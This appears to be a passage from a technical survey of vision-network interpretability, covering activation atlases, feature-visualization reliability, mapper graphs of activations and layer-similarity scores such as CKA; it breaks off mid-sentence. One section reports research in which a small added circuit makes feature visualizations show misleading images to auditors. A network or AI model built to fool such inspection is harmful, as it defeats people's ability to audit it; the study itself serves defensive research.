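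At block 3b, the tiles look like textures and simple patterns. By 4c, many resemble things one can name, such as eyes, leaves and water, which help in recognising many classes. At 5b they are closer to the classes themselves. The Google announcement of *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* illustrates the change with the tiles that support "cabbage". They are unspecific at 3b, show leaves that could belong to any plant at 4c, and show leaves curled into balls at 5b.

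The atlas for layer 4c has a region of animal heads, with eyes, fur and noses that could belong to many mammals. Below it are animals' backs, then legs and feet on different kinds of ground, then bare ground, and finally beaches and open water. The bare ground tiles support the class "sandbar", but also "doormat" and "ant". The water tiles support classes of sea animals, though they show no sea animals. "Hippopotamus" and "lakeside" occur among "starfish" and "stingray", so this part of the map doesn't separate lakes from oceans. Other regions contain printed text, fruit sorted mostly by colour, and people, whose tiles support "bow tie", "flute" and "basketball". The people have a uniform skin colour, which Carter and colleagues suspect reflects the training photographs.

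Some features that are separate in the middle of the network appear together near the end. At layer 4c, sand and water have separate tiles, and both support the class "sandbar". At 5b, a single tile shows sand and water together. Receptive fields are wider at 5b, so a vector there can cover more of a beach. The tile shows that the two features occur in one averaged vector, but not whether the network has a neuron specifically for the combination.

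Other regions divide in deeper layers. Block 4a has a vague area of mammals. By 4b, animals and people are in separate regions with some fruit and other food between them, and from 4c to 4e the regions split into narrower ones that Carter and colleagues call "peninsulas". Fabrics with similar textures are grouped together in 4b, while later blocks have tiles for particular kinds of clothing. In 5a, separate tiles for menus, crossword puzzles and rulers replace the text and pattern tiles of 4b.

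To study one class, Carter and colleagues faded out every tile that contributed little to it. For "fireboat" at layer 4d, the remaining regions showed windows, cranes and water. The windows supported "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", so windows alone would not identify the boat, and the surroundings help tell the two apart. The example suggests that the network recognises a fireboat from parts it also uses for other classes. But attribution is only approximate at 4d, which is several blocks from the logits, and Carter and colleagues say they cherry-picked the regions for this comparison.

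The researchers also built atlases for single classes, using only the relevant vectors. They placed these vectors with t-SNE, which usually gave better results for the sparser samples. The choice of vectors affects the map. Keeping only vectors that support "snorkel" more than any other class includes weak ones, such as background water, but can leave out fish, which support other classes more strongly. Selecting vectors by the size of their attribution to "snorkel" includes the fish. The atlas for "great white shark" contained a tile resembling a baseball, so the researchers tried pasting baseballs into pictures of whales.

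### How much of the layout to believe

No flat map can preserve all the distances between a layer's activation vectors. A plane can contain at most three points that are all equally far apart, while a 512-dimensional space can contain 513. Both t-SNE and UMAP also tend to expand dense groups and shrink sparse ones. The size of a region on the map is therefore a poor guide to how widely its vectors spread, and the gap between two regions may not reflect how different they are. Carter and colleagues optionally enlarged tiles that contain many vectors, but the number of vectors in a tile still depends on where the layout put them.

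This weakens the evidence that one mammal region becomes several peninsulas more than it weakens some of the atlas's other findings, because the peninsulas depend on the large-scale shape of the layout, which the methods preserve least well. The finding that layer 4c has tiles of leaves and layer 5b has tiles of whole cabbages is less affected, since it depends mainly on the averaged vectors. Carter and colleagues also traced smooth paths across the 4c map, for example from one fruit to many, or from water to beach to cliffs. They warn that nobody knows how these paths on the map run through the original space.

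Such distortion appears in maps of language model features. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (2025) maps 65,000 learned features per layer of Gemma 2 2B. For a set of everyday objects, UMAP showed two large clusters in the middle layers. A mapper graph, which groups points in the original space, showed many smaller clusters that UMAP did not.

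The number of neighbours, the choice between t-SNE and UMAP, and the width of the grid cells can all change an atlas. Cells that are too wide average away important features, much as wide bars hide details in a histogram. In later versions, the cells get smaller as the reader zooms in, which helps with this problem but doesn't fix a poor layout.

Clustering the vectors directly, without flattening them first, would avoid some of these problems. Carter and colleagues tried k-means, which divides the vectors into a chosen number of groups and represents each group by its centre. They also tried a version of k-means based on angles, and a different method called DBSCAN. They found the resulting images "subjectively worse and less interpretable". A grid also lets readers zoom while keeping the tiles in place. These are good reasons to prefer the atlas for browsing, but they don't make it more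 accurate, and Carter and colleagues suggest that a more principled clustering method might be better.

Each layer gets its own layout, so dog snouts may be at the top left of one map and the bottom right of the next. A reader has to find the matching regions by eye. Two slightly different networks are hard to compare for the same reason, which is partly why the makers of atlases consider atlases inadequate for guiding changes to a network.

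In *NeuroCartography* (2021), Park, Das and colleagues mapped neurons instead of activation vectors. They put neurons from all of InceptionV1's blocks on one page, with those that often respond together close to each other. For example, the neighbours of one dog-face neuron include a furry-head neuron from 4d and a furry-body neuron from 4e. Unlike an atlas, such a map can show which neurons are involved in a feature. But each neuron has only one place on the map, so it can't show the many combinations in which the same neuron takes part.

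An atlas samples combinations that occur, but it doesn't show how they are built. In the toy layer, (1, 1) is halfway between the two kinds of edge, and its coordinates show that it combines them. An atlas would show three tiles without indicating that one combines the other two. With hundreds of neurons, a feature may be related to many others at once, and a page has too few directions to put it next to them all.

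### Are the images themselves reliable?

Even with a perfect layout, an atlas depends on feature visualizations to show what the vectors mean. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues challenged the reliability of these visualizations in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023). They deliberately made InceptionV1 produce misleading visualizations by adding a small circuit to its last layer, with a detector that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images made during feature visualization. For example, a neuron would respond normally to feathers in photographs, but for synthetic images the circuit switched to a different neuron, so the visualization showed a doughnut. They could also make it show the Mona Lisa. The network's top-1 accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

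The researchers also used a second method that needed no detector. Feature visualization often produces much larger activations than any photograph does, so they added neurons to a ResNet-50 that stay inactive until activations get that large. Feature visualization then produced nearly identical images for all 512 neurons of one layer, while the network's accuracy stayed the same. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to audit a network supplied by someone else, but InceptionV1 contains no such circuits.

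Their test of the ordinary InceptionV1 is more relevant to the atlas. In each layer, they compared the activations produced by visualizations of the network's classes with those produced by photographs of the same class. A score of 1 meant the activations were as similar as those from two photographs of one class, and 0 meant they were as similar as those from photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 for the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the early and middle layers, the activations for a synthetic cat were therefore about as different from those for a real cat as the activations for a picture of a pizza would be.

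This test used images that maximize a class's logit. An atlas tile is instead optimized to match an average of activation vectors from real photographs. Running the tile back through the network and measuring the angle between its vector and that average shows how close the match is. A small angle would show that the tile resembles the photographs' average at that layer, but the tile and the photographs could still have different activations in earlier layers.

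Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, in general, a neuron's response to other images can't be predicted from the images that activate it most and least. The same is true of much simpler functions, just as the shape of a landscape can't be worked out from its highest and lowest points. Visualizations could still be useful for particular trained networks, because the proof only rules out a guarantee for every possible network. The researchers recommend using visualizations to find hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always looking at real examples as well.

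Tests with people suggest that feature visualizations help a little. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues asked participants which of two parts of a photograph would change a neuron's activation more if it were covered. Participants were right 60% of the time without help, 68% after seeing feature visualizations, and 66% to 67% after seeing other aids such as strongly activating photographs. Feature visualizations are supposed to isolate what causes the response, but they gave no clear advantage over real images.

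Newer methods try to make the images more natural. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced MACO, which treats an image as a sum of waves. MACO keeps the strength of each wave fixed and lets the search change only where the crests fall, so the image can't fill up with fine noise (*Sparks of Explainability*, 2025). *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) guides the search with statistics of features from real images, to avoid artifacts and repeated patterns.

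Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that looking for a single best image is the wrong goal. They instead draw images from the distribution

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is how likely $x$ is as a natural image, $s(x)$ is the feature's activation, and $\beta$ sets how strongly to favour high activations. They prove that no other distribution with the same average activation stays closer to natural images, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions. In practice, however, $p$ comes from a diffusion model, a network that generates images. This brings back the problem with learned generators, because the model may add details that the feature doesn't require.

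### Newer maps

Recent maps often show neurons or learned features instead of activation vectors. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes each neuron of a ResNet-50 by the 50 images that activate it most strongly. A second network, trained to relate images to text, turns those images into a single vector for the neuron, and UMAP places the neurons according to these vectors. The method labels clusters automatically and can describe neurons from different networks in the same terms. The maps of all three ResNet-50 versions in the paper have regions for plants, animals, vehicles and textures, but the regions are arranged differently. However, two neurons are close together if the second network gives their images similar vectors, whether or not the classifier treats them alike.

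*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) offers an interactive UMAP map of 32,000 features from DINOv2, a vision transformer. Lines connect features that tend to occur together, which restores some of the information about combinations that an atlas loses. The paper advises caution about large-scale clusters, for the same reasons that apply to atlases.

In the most direct successor, *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), Gustav, Wolf and colleagues made atlases from microscope images of tissue, using UNI, a 24-layer vision transformer for pathology. They took one vector per image, placed the vectors with t-SNE, and used grids of 10×10 or 20×20 cells. They scored each tile by the squared distance between its activations and the cell's average, so it had to match the average's length as well as its direction. As with InceptionV1, early layers showed simple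 structures and deeper ones showed more detail. They used layer 14 for most of the work because deeper layers gave more specialized and fragmented maps.

They also tested whether experts could read the tiles, which Carter and colleagues had not done. Four pathologists labelled each tile, and the researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss' κ, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For nine types of colorectal tissue, κ was 0.75 on real images, 0.58 on atlas tiles and 0.31 on images made to maximize a class's logit. The atlas tiles were thus harder to read than real tissue but easier than the images of single classes. Labels based on attribution agreed with the pathologists about as well as the pathologists agreed with one another.

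For cancers, κ was 0.82 with five types and all adenocarcinomas under one label. It was 0.37 with eleven types and the same broad label, and 0.11 with every type separate. Gustav and colleagues attribute the decline to cancers that look alike, since the pathologists also agreed less on real images of them. But the drop from 0.75 to 0.58 for ordinary tissue suggests that the atlas also loses some information, whether in the network, the averaging or the making of the images. Agreement shows that the pathologists read a tile in the same way, but not that the network uses what they saw. The researchers leave for future work whether the tiles stay the same when the search starts from different noise.

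## What do clusters, branches and loops in the activations show?

An activation atlas flattens a layer's point cloud before grouping the vectors, so a cluster or gap in the atlas may come from the flattening. The mapper algorithm instead groups the vectors in the full activation space and then draws the groups as a graph. Each node is a cluster of vectors, and each edge joins two clusters that share vectors. A chain of clusters may split in two, which is called a branch or bifurcation, or close into a loop.

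Mapper, which Singh, Mémoli and Carlsson published in 2007, has become a standard tool of topological data analysis, the study of the shape of data. In *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023), Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera reviewed how researchers apply this field to neural networks and found more work on internal representations and activations than on any other aspect.

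### Mapper on a noisy circle

Rathore and colleagues give an example in which the data are points scattered closely around a circle of radius 1. Mapper needs a function, called the filter function or lens, that gives each point a number. They use each point's distance from the lowest point in the data, which runs from 0 at the bottom of the circle to about 2 at the top. They divide this range into three intervals with a 30% overlap, so some points belong to two intervals.

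| Distance from the lowest point | Part of the circle | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.83 | Bottom | 1 |
| 0.58 to 1.42 | Left and right sides | 2 |
| 1.17 to 2 | Top | 1 |

Mapper clusters the points in each interval separately. The left and right sides of the circle are too far apart to form one cluster, so the middle interval produces two. Points at distances between 0.58 and 0.83 belong to both the lowest and the middle interval. Some of them are on the left and some on the right, so the bottom cluster gets an edge to each side. The top cluster gets two edges in the same way, and the four nodes form a loop:

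```
      top
     /   \
  left   right
     \   /
     bottom
```

The usual clustering algorithm is DBSCAN, which takes a radius, written ε, and a minimum number of points. A point with at least that many points within the radius is a core point. Core points within the radius of each other join the same cluster, so a cluster can grow into a long chain whose ends are far apart. Other points join a cluster if they are within the radius of one of its core points, and DBSCAN discards the rest as outliers. In the circle example, a radius above about 1.1 would bridge the narrowest gap between the two sides in the middle interval, so the sides would merge into one cluster and the loop would become a chain of three nodes.

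The choice of lens can also remove the loop. If the lens were the distance from the circle's centre, every point would have a value near 1, and each interval would contain a thin but complete ring. DBSCAN would turn each ring into one cluster, and the graph would be a chain.

### Branches and loops in InceptionV1

For TopoAct, Rathore and colleagues used the norm of each activation vector as the lens. A loop around the origin at a constant distance would therefore disappear from their graphs, just as a circle does when the lens is distance from its centre.

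They built each graph of InceptionV1 from 300,000 vectors and divided the range of norms into 70 intervals that overlapped by 20%, 30% or 50%. They set DBSCAN's radius to either 1,000 in every layer or a value chosen for each layer. Three overlaps and two ways of setting the radius give six graphs for each of the nine blocks, or 54 in total. Each graph took 15 to 30 minutes to compute on servers with at least 128 processor cores.

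Edges in these graphs join clusters from neighbouring intervals, so the vectors get steadily longer or shorter along a chain. At a branch, vectors of one length form a single cluster and those of the next length form two. In a loop, the chain splits at one length and rejoins at another.

To interpret a node, users see its three most common classes, some example pictures and a feature visualization of its average vector. Rathore and colleagues describe five structures in detail, all from graphs with 30% overlap:

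| Structure | Block | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Branch: animal legs and human faces | 4c | 1,330 (chosen for the layer) |
| Branch: wheels and tyre treads | 4c | 1,330 (chosen for the layer) |
| Loop: fur, noses, ears and eyes of mammals | 4d | 1,000 (fixed) |
| Branch: bird faces and mammal faces | 5a | 1,000 (fixed) |
| Loop: faces, bodies and legs of birds | 5a | 790 (chosen for the layer) |

The leg–face branch starts from a cluster of 381 vectors whose most common classes are "rugby ball", "Indian elephant" and "wig". The pictures include rugby players and elephants, with both legs and faces, and people wearing wigs. One arm of the branch contains legs, mostly from pictures labelled as dogs or horses. The visualizations in the other arm look like distorted human faces, and the pictures there contain people, often in close-up. ImageNet has so few classes of person that this group would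 be easy to miss from the labels alone.

TopoAct displays whole pictures, although each activation vector comes from a single patch. If an example picture shows a rugby player, the reader can't tell whether the vector came from a leg, a face or the grass. The interpretation therefore relies heavily on the feature visualizations.

The bird–mammal branch at 5a begins with 398 vectors from classes such as "oystercatcher" and "Brittany spaniel". One arm shows bird faces in profile, with an eye and a beak, and the other shows the eyes and snouts of dogs, wolves and foxes. Colours and textures change along both arms. The visualization for the starting cluster looks like a bird's face combined with a dog's. As with atlas tiles, averaging could produce this mixture even if every patch showed only one of the two animals.

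The mammal loop at 4d has six clusters, all with dog breeds and foxes among their main classes. In order around the loop, the visualizations show body fur in the first cluster, fur that may surround a nose in the second, and ears in the third and fourth. The fifth cluster is hard to interpret and includes Siamese cats and hogs, and the sixth shows eyes and noses. Rathore and colleagues suggest that some loops capture different aspects of one kind of object, while branches separate different features.

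The evidence for this reading of loops is weak. A loop requires only that the vectors form two clusters in one range of norms and single clusters at slightly lower and higher norms. The gap between the two clusters could be real, or the sample might contain too few patches there for DBSCAN to connect them. A larger sample or a slightly larger radius could close the gap. The mammal loop is easy to check because the radius chosen for 4d was 980, almost the same as the fixed radius of 1,000, so a robust loop should appear in both graphs.

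Rathore and colleagues also found two hubs with many branches in the overall layout of block 5b. Each hub was surrounded by clusters of square, round, pointed and bottle-shaped objects, but the objects around one hub came from almost completely different classes than those around the other. They call such observations speculative.

### Testing the leg–face branch

Rathore and colleagues tested whether the leg–face branch was an artefact of mapper by using principal component analysis (PCA), which projects points onto the directions in which they vary most. When they applied PCA to the branch's own vectors, the leg and face arms extended in two distinct directions. No branch was visible in a PCA of all 300,000 vectors from 4c. They then applied PCA to the roughly 86,000 vectors inside the smallest box that contained the branch's vectors, and the branch's vectors formed clusters that stood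 apart from their neighbours. They concluded that the branch "is not spurious".

The test shows only that the grouping is visible without mapper, and that the arms differ in direction as well as length. It doesn't show that the cloud forks at this point, or that a different set of images would produce the same fork. Mapper had already selected these vectors because they were close together, so finding them bunched in another view of the same data isn't surprising. The two arms were also in separate clusters to begin with, and the box held 29% of all the vectors in the layer, too many for a close neighbourhood.

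UMAP and t-SNE, the methods used for atlases, scattered the branch's vectors across the whole plot. Rathore and colleagues take this as a sign that these methods miss the branch. But both methods are designed to keep close neighbours together, so the scatter may also mean that many of these vectors have their nearest neighbours outside the branch. Mapper can separate such neighbours because it clusters each range of norms separately, and because DBSCAN can link distant vectors through a chain of others.

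A stronger test would repeat the analysis on new images and check whether the same fork appears. Another would run mapper on artificial points with the same averages and correlations as the activations but no forks. If those graphs had about as many branches as the real one, a branch in the real graph would be weak evidence that the activations themselves fork, although its two arms could still contain recognisably different patches.

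### Class branches in ResNet-18

In the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Rathore and colleagues found branches that match the classes. In the last layer, a cluster of horse and deer images splits into one branch for each animal. They saw no clear split in earlier layers, and suggest that such a graph shows where a network begins to tell two classes apart. If the network still confuses the two classes, an engineer could widen the later layers or add training images of those classes. A cluster of frog and cat images also splits in the last layer. Rathore and colleagues suggest that the network groups some of these images because the animals have similar postures.

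Purvine and colleagues studied this more systematically, using all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and six layers of a ResNet-18. They also used the norm as the lens, with 40 intervals and 25% overlap. They made graphs from random patches, from all patches, and from the patches with the most foreground or background. They coloured the nodes by class, with pie charts for nodes that contained more than one class.

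At layer 16, the last convolutional layer, the graphs had a centre of mixed-class nodes with low norms and branches of single-class nodes with higher norms. This pattern faded towards the earlier layers. Random patches and all patches gave similar graphs, so the branches at layer 16 don't depend on which random position represents an image. At layer 15, class branches were clear with foreground patches but less obvious with random patches or all patches. Background patches also separated by class at layers 15 and 16.

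The layer where a split first appears therefore depends on which patches the researchers choose. The network may also be able to distinguish classes that show no split. For example, horses and deer could occupy neighbouring regions with no gap wide enough for DBSCAN to separate them, and a later layer could still tell them apart.

The norm partly explains why these graphs have a mixed centre and single-class arms. Short vectors are all near the origin, and therefore near each other, whatever their directions. Suppose the vectors of two classes lie along two lines from the origin, separated by an angle θ. At norm r, the lines are 2r sin(θ/2) apart, and DBSCAN can merge the classes as long as

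$$r \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2\sin(\theta/2)}$$

Purvine and colleagues used a radius of 8.71 for random patches at layer 16. With that radius, two classes at right angles would separate at a norm of about 6.2, and two classes 30° apart at about 16.8. The arms are evidence that the classes point in different directions, but where a fork appears also depends on the radius.

This simple geometry fits a pattern that Zhou, Jenne and colleagues noticed at the same layer in *Comparing Mapper Graphs of Artificial Neuron Activations*. Cars and trucks share a branch for longer than other classes before they split, which the researchers attribute to the similarity of the pictures. One would expect a late split if the network gives cars and trucks vectors that point in similar directions.

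Purvine and colleagues also tested the effect of noise by adding random values to every pixel. At a standard deviation of 0.1, the graphs of layer 16 hardly changed. With more noise, the classes became harder to separate, as one would expect if the network was making more mistakes. At 0.3, the graph from the five patches with the most foreground still had clear branches, but the branches were less distinct in the graphs from all patches and from the single top foreground patch. They judged all these graphs by eye. They also kept the radius they had chosen for the clean images, so some of the change may come from a radius that no longer suited the data.

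Repeating the experiment with ResNet-18, InceptionV1, InceptionV3 and AlexNet, all trained on ImageNet, also produced class branches in the last layer of each network. This shows that the result extends beyond ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. However, the repeat used 13,000 images from only ten classes, which is an easier test than using all 1,000 ImageNet classes, because activation vectors from the other 990 might fill the gaps between branches.

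The CIFAR-10 graphs have a similar limitation because they come from the training images. A network usually classifies those better than new images, so graphs of new ones might have less distinct branches.

### How mixed is a node?

To put numbers on the separation of classes, Purvine and colleagues defined the purity of a node as

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{c_i}$$

where $c_i$ is the number of classes in node $i$. The purity of an activation vector is the average purity of the nodes that contain it. A vector that belongs to one node with purity 1 and another with purity 0.5 scores 0.75. The purity of a class is the average over all its vectors.

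By these measures, purity rose towards the last layers, which matches the pictures. The sampling rule had little effect, though purity tended to be slightly higher for the five patches with the most foreground and lower for random patches. Every class scored below 0.6 in every layer.

These scores are hard to interpret because the formula ignores how many vectors belong to each class. The share of the most common class in a node would distinguish cases that purity treats as equal:

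| Vectors in the node | Purity | Share of the most common class |
|---|---|---|
| 100 deer | 1 | 1 |
| 99 deer, 1 horse | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 50 deer, 50 horses | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 91 deer, 1 from each of the other nine classes | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 10 from each of the ten classes | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A single image of a horse in a node of deer images halves the node's purity, however large the node is. Larger nodes are more likely to contain an image from another class, so purity depends on node size, and therefore on the radius and the number of intervals. If nodes are smaller in later layers, purity could rise even if the classes are no better separated. Purity could also understate the separation at layer 16, where a few misclassified images can lower the purity of an otherwise uniform branch.

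A vector that DBSCAN discards as an outlier belongs to no node, so its purity is undefined. With a small radius, the purity scores could cover only the vectors in the densest parts of the cloud, and those vectors may be the easiest to separate.

### Matching the graphs of two layers

Purvine and colleagues compared the graphs of different layers by eye. A numerical comparison is difficult because one layer's graph may have 60 nodes and another's 90, with no rule for which node corresponds to which. *Mapper Comparison with Wasserstein Metrics* had addressed this problem in 2018 with optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. As *A Probabilistic Interpretation of the Ball Mapper Graph* (2026) explains, the method spreads a fixed amount of weight over each graph's nodes and moves it from one graph to the other. One node's weight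 can go to several nodes in the other graph, so the nodes don't need to match one to one.

Zhou and colleagues applied this idea to activations. They took one vector per image from the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images at every layer, so each mapper node is also a set of images, and nodes from different layers can be compared by their members. In the simplest version, the cost of moving weight from node y to node y′ is the number of images that belong to one of them but not the other. If ξ(y, y′) is the weight moved between them, the distance d between the graphs is given by

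$$d^2 = \min_{\xi}\sum_{y,\,y'} \mathrm{cost}(y,y')\,\xi(y,y')$$

Suppose that one layer groups six images as {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and the next groups them as {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6}. Image 4 has changed groups. Zhou and colleagues give larger nodes more weight, which here means 1/2 and 1/2 in the first layer, and 2/3 and 1/3 in the second. The cheapest plan makes three moves:

| From | To | Weight | Cost | Weight × cost |
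|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 1/2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| {4, 5, 6} | {5, 6} | 1/3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| {4, 5, 6} | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 1/6 | 5 | 0.83 |

The total is 1.67, so the distance is about 1.29. If both layers grouped the images the same way, the distance would be 0.

The researchers measured the distance from each of layers 4, 8, 12, 13, 14 and 15 to layer 16. They expected the distance to shrink with depth as the network became better at separating the classes. With the simple cost, it roughly did, for both random and foreground patches. They also tried two costs based on the shortest paths between nodes, where an edge's length depended on how many images its two nodes shared. With both, the distance rose sharply at layer 14, and they have no explanation for the rise.

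Zhou and colleagues prefer the simple cost because it depends only on whether nodes overlap, which determines how the graph is connected, and not on how much. This is reasonable, but the simple cost is also the one that gave the results they expected. Those results can also be explained by the network's structure. Layer 15 feeds directly into layer 16, and ResNet's shortcut connections carry activations forward, so neighbouring layers would probably group images similarly even if neither separated the classes well.

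The transport plan also shows where the groups in one layer end up in the next. Zhou and colleagues coloured the single-class nodes at layer 15 by class and passed each colour along the strongest match to layer 16. Many nodes at layer 16 received the colour of their own class, and the match was especially clear in two branches. So much of the class structure at layer 16 already exists at layer 15, even with random patches, where the layer 15 branches are harder to see.

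### How much depends on the settings

A mapper graph depends on the lens, the number of intervals, their overlap, the clustering algorithm and its settings. Purvine and colleagues chose the number of intervals, the overlap and the minimum cluster size by hand. They set the clustering radius with the "elbow" method, which Rathore and colleagues also used when they chose a separate radius for each layer. The method is to sort the distances from each point to its fifth-nearest neighbour and find where they begin to rise steeply. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but the curve of sorted distances may have no sharp bend.

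Rathore and colleagues used different settings for their two main ResNet-18 examples, although both come from the same layer. The horse–deer graph has 40 intervals and 20% overlap, and the frog–cat graph has 100 intervals and 40% overlap. At block 5a of InceptionV1, the bird–mammal branch and the bird loop come from graphs with different radii. The researchers warn that users may "tune the parameters until they see what they want to see". They also selected their examples from a much larger set of branches and loops and don't report how many of the others had no clear meaning.

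Mapper's settings can change its graph a lot, even for simple shapes. In *A numerical measure of the instability of Mapper-type algorithms* (2019), Belchí, Brodzki and colleagues ran mapper on 5,000 points around two circles, one inside the other. With a small DBSCAN radius, the graph contained both circles and some spurious fragments. The fragments disappeared as the radius grew to 0.09. Above 0.1, the inner circle began to lose detail. It vanished from the graph at about 0.32, and at about 0.45 the two circles began to merge. In another experiment, the inner circle appeared as a loop or a single cluster depending on the number of intervals and their overlap.

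They also proposed measuring this instability by running mapper on several overlapping subsets of the data. For each pair of subsets, they match the clusters as well as possible and count the points that still end up in different clusters. The instability is the average share of such points. It tended to peak at settings where the graph's structure changed, such as the radius at which the inner circle vanished. They recommend measuring instability over a wide range of settings and choosing a setting where it is at a local minimum.

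More intervals can create loops that aren't in the data. In *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms*, Sen, Singh and Tiwari (2026) tested mapper on a sheet rolled into a spiral with a hole cut in it. The graph had one loop with 8 or 15 intervals and 11 loops with 25, which they call a "topological explosion". This is a reason to check whether a loop remains when the number of intervals changes. It doesn't show that TopoAct's loops are false, since 70 intervals may suit 300,000 vectors better than 25 suit about 2,000 points.

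An artefact can recur across repeated samples. Sen and colleagues also tested Ball Mapper, a variant that covers the data with balls instead of using a lens and intervals. Over 50 random resamples of the spiral, its number of loops varied by 8.8% of the average, compared with 14.9% for standard mapper. But Ball Mapper found hundreds of loops in a shape with at most two, because the overlapping balls formed a dense mesh. Purvine and colleagues compared random patches with all patches, and clean images with noisy ones. Their graphs were fairly stable under these changes to the data, but the comparisons don't show how the branches depend on the lens or the number of intervals.

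Mathematical guarantees for mapper graphs apply only under restrictive conditions. Carrière and Oudot proved limits on how much a mapper graph can differ from an idealised version of the same shape, but only for data that come from a smooth surface or its higher-dimensional equivalent. A related method for choosing settings requires a sufficiently large and well-behaved sample, a condition that Rathore and colleagues could not verify for activations. *Hotspot identification for Mapper graphs* (2020) notes that the clustering step is also unstable, which makes the whole graph unstable in general.

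Using the norm as the lens affects which structures are easy to study. In InceptionV1, most norms fall near the middle of their range, so intervals of equal width contain very different numbers of vectors. TopoAct's clusters range from a handful of vectors to thousands. In a very large cluster, the three most common classes may represent the contents poorly. The branches and loops that Rathore and colleagues describe come from relatively small clusters, whose averages are easier to interpret. The researchers suggest using narrower intervals where vectors are dense, so that each interval holds about the same number.

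A different lens could reveal different structures. Each neuron's scale is arbitrary, but rescaling a single neuron could move vectors into other intervals and change the distances that DBSCAN uses. A branch that appeared with several lenses, radii and numbers of intervals would be stronger evidence than one from a single graph. TopoAct's public demo has six graphs for each block, which differ in radius and overlap, but the paper shows only one for each of its InceptionV1 examples.

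## How can two layers be compared when their neurons do not match?

Block 4c of InceptionV1 has 512 neurons and block 5b has 1,024, so an activation vector at 4c can't be subtracted from one at 5b to see how much has changed. Subtraction would not be meaningful for layers of equal width either, because neuron 5 of one layer might respond to fur and neuron 5 of the next to wheels. If the network were retrained from different random weights, the fur neuron would probably be at a different position in the layer, if there was one at all.

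The same images pass through every layer, so Mapper graphs avoid the problem by treating each node as a set of images. Most other methods also rely on these shared images, comparing how each layer arranges them. If two layers both place huskies close to wolves and far from fire engines, they have something in common, regardless of which neurons are responsible.

### Distances instead of neurons

Suppose layer A has two neurons, and four images produce the vectors in the second column below. Layer B has the same vectors rotated by 45°. Layer C has only A's first neuron.

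| Image | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (−0.71, −0.71) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (0.71, −0.71) | 0 |

Comparing A and B neuron by neuron makes them look rather different. The correlation between their first neurons is only 0.71, and so is the correlation between their second neurons. But the points form a square of the same size in both layers, and a later layer with suitably adjusted weights could compute the same thing from either. The distances between the images show this directly:

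| Pair of images | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Each of the other four pairs | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |

A dissimilarity matrix arranges these distances in a square table, with one row and one column for each image. Its size depends on the number of images, not neurons, so the tables of any two layers have the same shape. Neuroscientists compare brain regions by measuring the correlation between corresponding entries of two such tables, a method called representational similarity analysis (RSA). The correlation between A and B is 1. The correlation between A and C is 0, because A's two largest distances correspond to the largest and the smallest distance in C.

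### CCA, Procrustes distance and CKA

Three other scores are computed directly from the activations. Let X and Y be the activation tables of two layers, with one row per image, one column per neuron, and each column's mean subtracted.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's neurons and a weighted sum of Y's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the narrower layer has no directions left. The score is the average of these correlations, or of their squares. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced a version that first discards the directions in which a layer varies least. The usual setting keeps enough directions to account for 99% of the variance. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) instead keeps ten directions per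 layer, so SVCCA scores from different papers may not be comparable.

The orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one cloud to bring it as close as possible to the other, and measures the gap that remains:

$$d = \min_Q \lVert Y - XQ\rVert^2 = \lVert X\rVert^2 + \lVert Y\rVert^2 - 2\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*$$

Here Q is a rotation or reflection, $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared entries), and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. If one layer is narrower, researchers add columns of zeros to its matrix until the widths match. They usually divide X and Y by their norms first, so that d lies between 0 and 2.

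The most widely used score is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks. In its linear form it is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert}$$

The numerator of CKA is large when neurons in one layer vary together with neurons in the other, whatever their order. Kornblith and colleagues show that it also measures how well the two layers' tables of dot products between images agree. CKA therefore compares the arrangement of the images in the two layers, much as RSA does, but with dot products instead of distances.

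For layer A, $X^{\top}X$ is a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 2, so its norm is √8, or 2.83. For layer B, $Y^{\top}Y$ has the same norm, and $\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert^2$ is 8, so the CKA between A and B is 8/(2.83 × 2.83) = 1. For layer C, $Y^{\top}X$ is (2, 0), whose squared norm is 4, and $\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert$ is 2, so the CKA between A and C is 4/(2.83 × 2) = 0.71.

The table shows what several changes to layer A do to each score.

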